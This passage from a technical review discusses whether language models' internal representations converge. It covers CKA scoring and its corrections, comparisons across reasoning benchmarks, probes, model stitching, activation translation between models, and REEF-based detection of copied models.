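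Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the CKA trend may have disappeared because of how the correction treats the highest score over all layers. This could happen if the highest real score and the highest shuffled score come from different layers. Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.6 with the correct pairing of inputs and 0.1 after shuffling, while another pair scores 0.5 both times. Correcting only the highest scores gives (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. Correcting each pair of layers first and then taking the highest gives (0.6 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.56. If such mismatches are more common in large models, correcting only the highest scores could remove a real trend.

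The second method also has a drawback, because it again picks the highest of many noisy values. So there is good evidence that larger models agree more on nearest neighbours, but whether their overall arrangements also converge is still an open question, as Shi and colleagues conclude.

### Similar activations, different answers

Even if models' activations converge, the models may not reason alike. Usama and Chang tested this in *Convergence Without Understanding* with the 800 reasoning problems described earlier, 200 from each of four benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. Their main analysis covers all 91 pairs of 14 chat models with up to 14 billion parameters. They used two larger models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, to check whether the results depend on scale.

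They first asked whether two models' activations are more alike when the models give the same answer. For each pair of models, they split the problems by the two answers and computed CKA separately for each group, using middle layers:

| The two models' answers | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.906 |
| Different | 0.951 |
| Both correct | 0.897 |
| Both wrong | 0.959 |
| One correct and one wrong | 0.935 |

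In 83 of the 91 pairs, similarity was higher where the answers differed, so high CKA doesn't guarantee that two models give the same answers. Disagreement may not be the cause of the higher similarity, though, because the groups differ in size and ordinary CKA is higher for smaller groups. The groups may also contain different mixes of subjects, and a large gap between subjects can raise CKA by itself.

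The same concern applies to their finding that models are more alike on hard problems than on easy ones, except in mathematics. Similarity was higher on hard problems by 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions and 0.007 for everyday situations, but lower by 0.122 in mathematics. These four differences average only 0.02, compared with 0.067 when all the problems are pooled, so much of the pooled difference may come from the mix of subjects in the hard and easy groups. The pooled difference was similar for the 70-billion-parameter models (0.062) and larger for four base models. The paper gives 0.117 for the base models, but its scores of 0.962 and 0.827 differ by 0.135.

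Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more widely on hard problems, and that this makes their activations more generic. In six models, attention was more spread out on problems that fewer models solved, with absolute correlations of 0.41–0.48. They didn't test whether changing the attention would change the similarity between models.

They also divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and the gap was above 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. They conclude that models process a problem in similar ways but produce answers differently. This result is hard to reconcile with the average CKA of 0.917 that the paper reports for deep layers. If the dividing point falls at different depths in different models, poorly matched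 layers could explain part of the drop.

Next, they trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model's answers were correct, and applied it to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Such a test would normally need a map between the two models' coordinates, but the method section doesn't describe one. When they removed the directions the probe relied on, only 1.5% of a model's answers changed, or 5.5% in a larger test. They take this as evidence that models share information about correctness without using it, but a probe that barely beats guessing may have found the wrong directions.

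Their most striking result is that the models were more alike before training than after. Average CKA between models fell from 0.864 with random weights to 0.612 after training, and nearest-neighbour agreement fell from 0.592 to 0.435. Much of the similarity between trained models may therefore come from the transformer design and from the texts themselves. Even a random network will give similar vectors to two texts that share many words, as problems from the same benchmark often do. Cárdenas Piepereit found that training increased nearest-neighbour agreement, but used single words as inputs, where the effect of shared words would be much weaker.

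The embedding layer had a CKA of 0.000, which Usama and Chang attribute to the models' different tokenizers. A simpler explanation is that all prompts end with the same token, so its embedding is the same for every problem and subtracting the mean leaves only zeros.

The similarity of two models' activations can still correlate with how the models behave together. Potter and colleagues had pairs of models play cooperative games and write together. In a word-guessing game, the predicted number of correct guesses was 66% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar one. More similar pairs also produced less original writing. Similarity in the early layers best predicted both outcomes. These findings are only correlations, but they remained after accounting for model size and differences in performance.

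### Passing activations from one model to another

A more direct test is to feed one model's activations into another and measure how well the combined network performs. In model stitching, which Bansal and colleagues used to compare networks in 2021, the first layers of model A process the input, a small trained connector converts their activations into input for model B's remaining layers, and those layers produce the output. Both models' weights stay fixed. If the combined network works nearly as well as B alone, A's activations contain the information B's later layers need, in a form the connector can convert.

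The connector should be simple, such as a single linear map, because a large one could learn to solve part of the task itself. Stitching an untrained A to the same B is a useful control. According to Usama and Chang, stitching generally works for early and middle layers and fails for late ones. Potter and colleagues point out that stitching takes much more computation than CKA because every pair of layers needs its own connector.

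Cárdenas Piepereit used small networks to translate one language model's middle-layer activations into another's. Translating from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 had worked no better than guessing. But in a test with 20 questions on three pairs of decoder-only models, the translated vector was closest to the correct question's vector 45–50% of the time.

Cárdenas Piepereit then gave the second model only the prompt "Answer:" and replaced its activation at the last token, after a middle layer, with the translated vector. The model generated up to 25 tokens. The test counted as a success if the activations for the generated text were closest to those for the original question. The control used the vector for a different question.

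| From | To | Success | Success with the wrong question's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | Phi-3-mini | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Mistral-7B | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | Mistral-7B | 0% | 3.3% |

Only the first pair showed an effect, and the evidence for it is weak. The 23.3% is seven successes in 30 trials (10 questions with three random seeds each). The significance test treats all 30 trials as independent. If the seven successes came from only three questions, the result would not be significant. The generated texts were also related to the question but not correct. For example, Phi-3-mini wrote about the area of a triangle after receiving the vector for "What is the square of 9?"

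Mistral-7B had the best translation score, 50%, but never succeeded when it had to use the translated vectors. One model may therefore be unable to use another's activations even if the two sets are similar or there is a good map between them. An earlier attempt failed because replacing the activation at the first token ruined everything the model generated afterwards, presumably by removing the massive activations there.

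### Recognising a copy

REEF, a method from 2024, uses CKA to identify a model's origin. It runs a suspected copy and the original on the same texts and checks whether their activations are unusually similar. Rotating the copy's residual stream could disguise it without changing its output, but this wouldn't affect the CKA score.

A high score alone doesn't prove copying, because CKA between separately developed models often averaged about 0.9 in tests by Usama and Chang. To count as evidence, the score has to be clearly higher than the scores for many unrelated models, tested on the same texts and with the same rule for pairing layers. A distilled copy is harder to judge, because its activations may resemble the teacher's closely, as in DistilGPT-2, or much less if it started from its own random weights.
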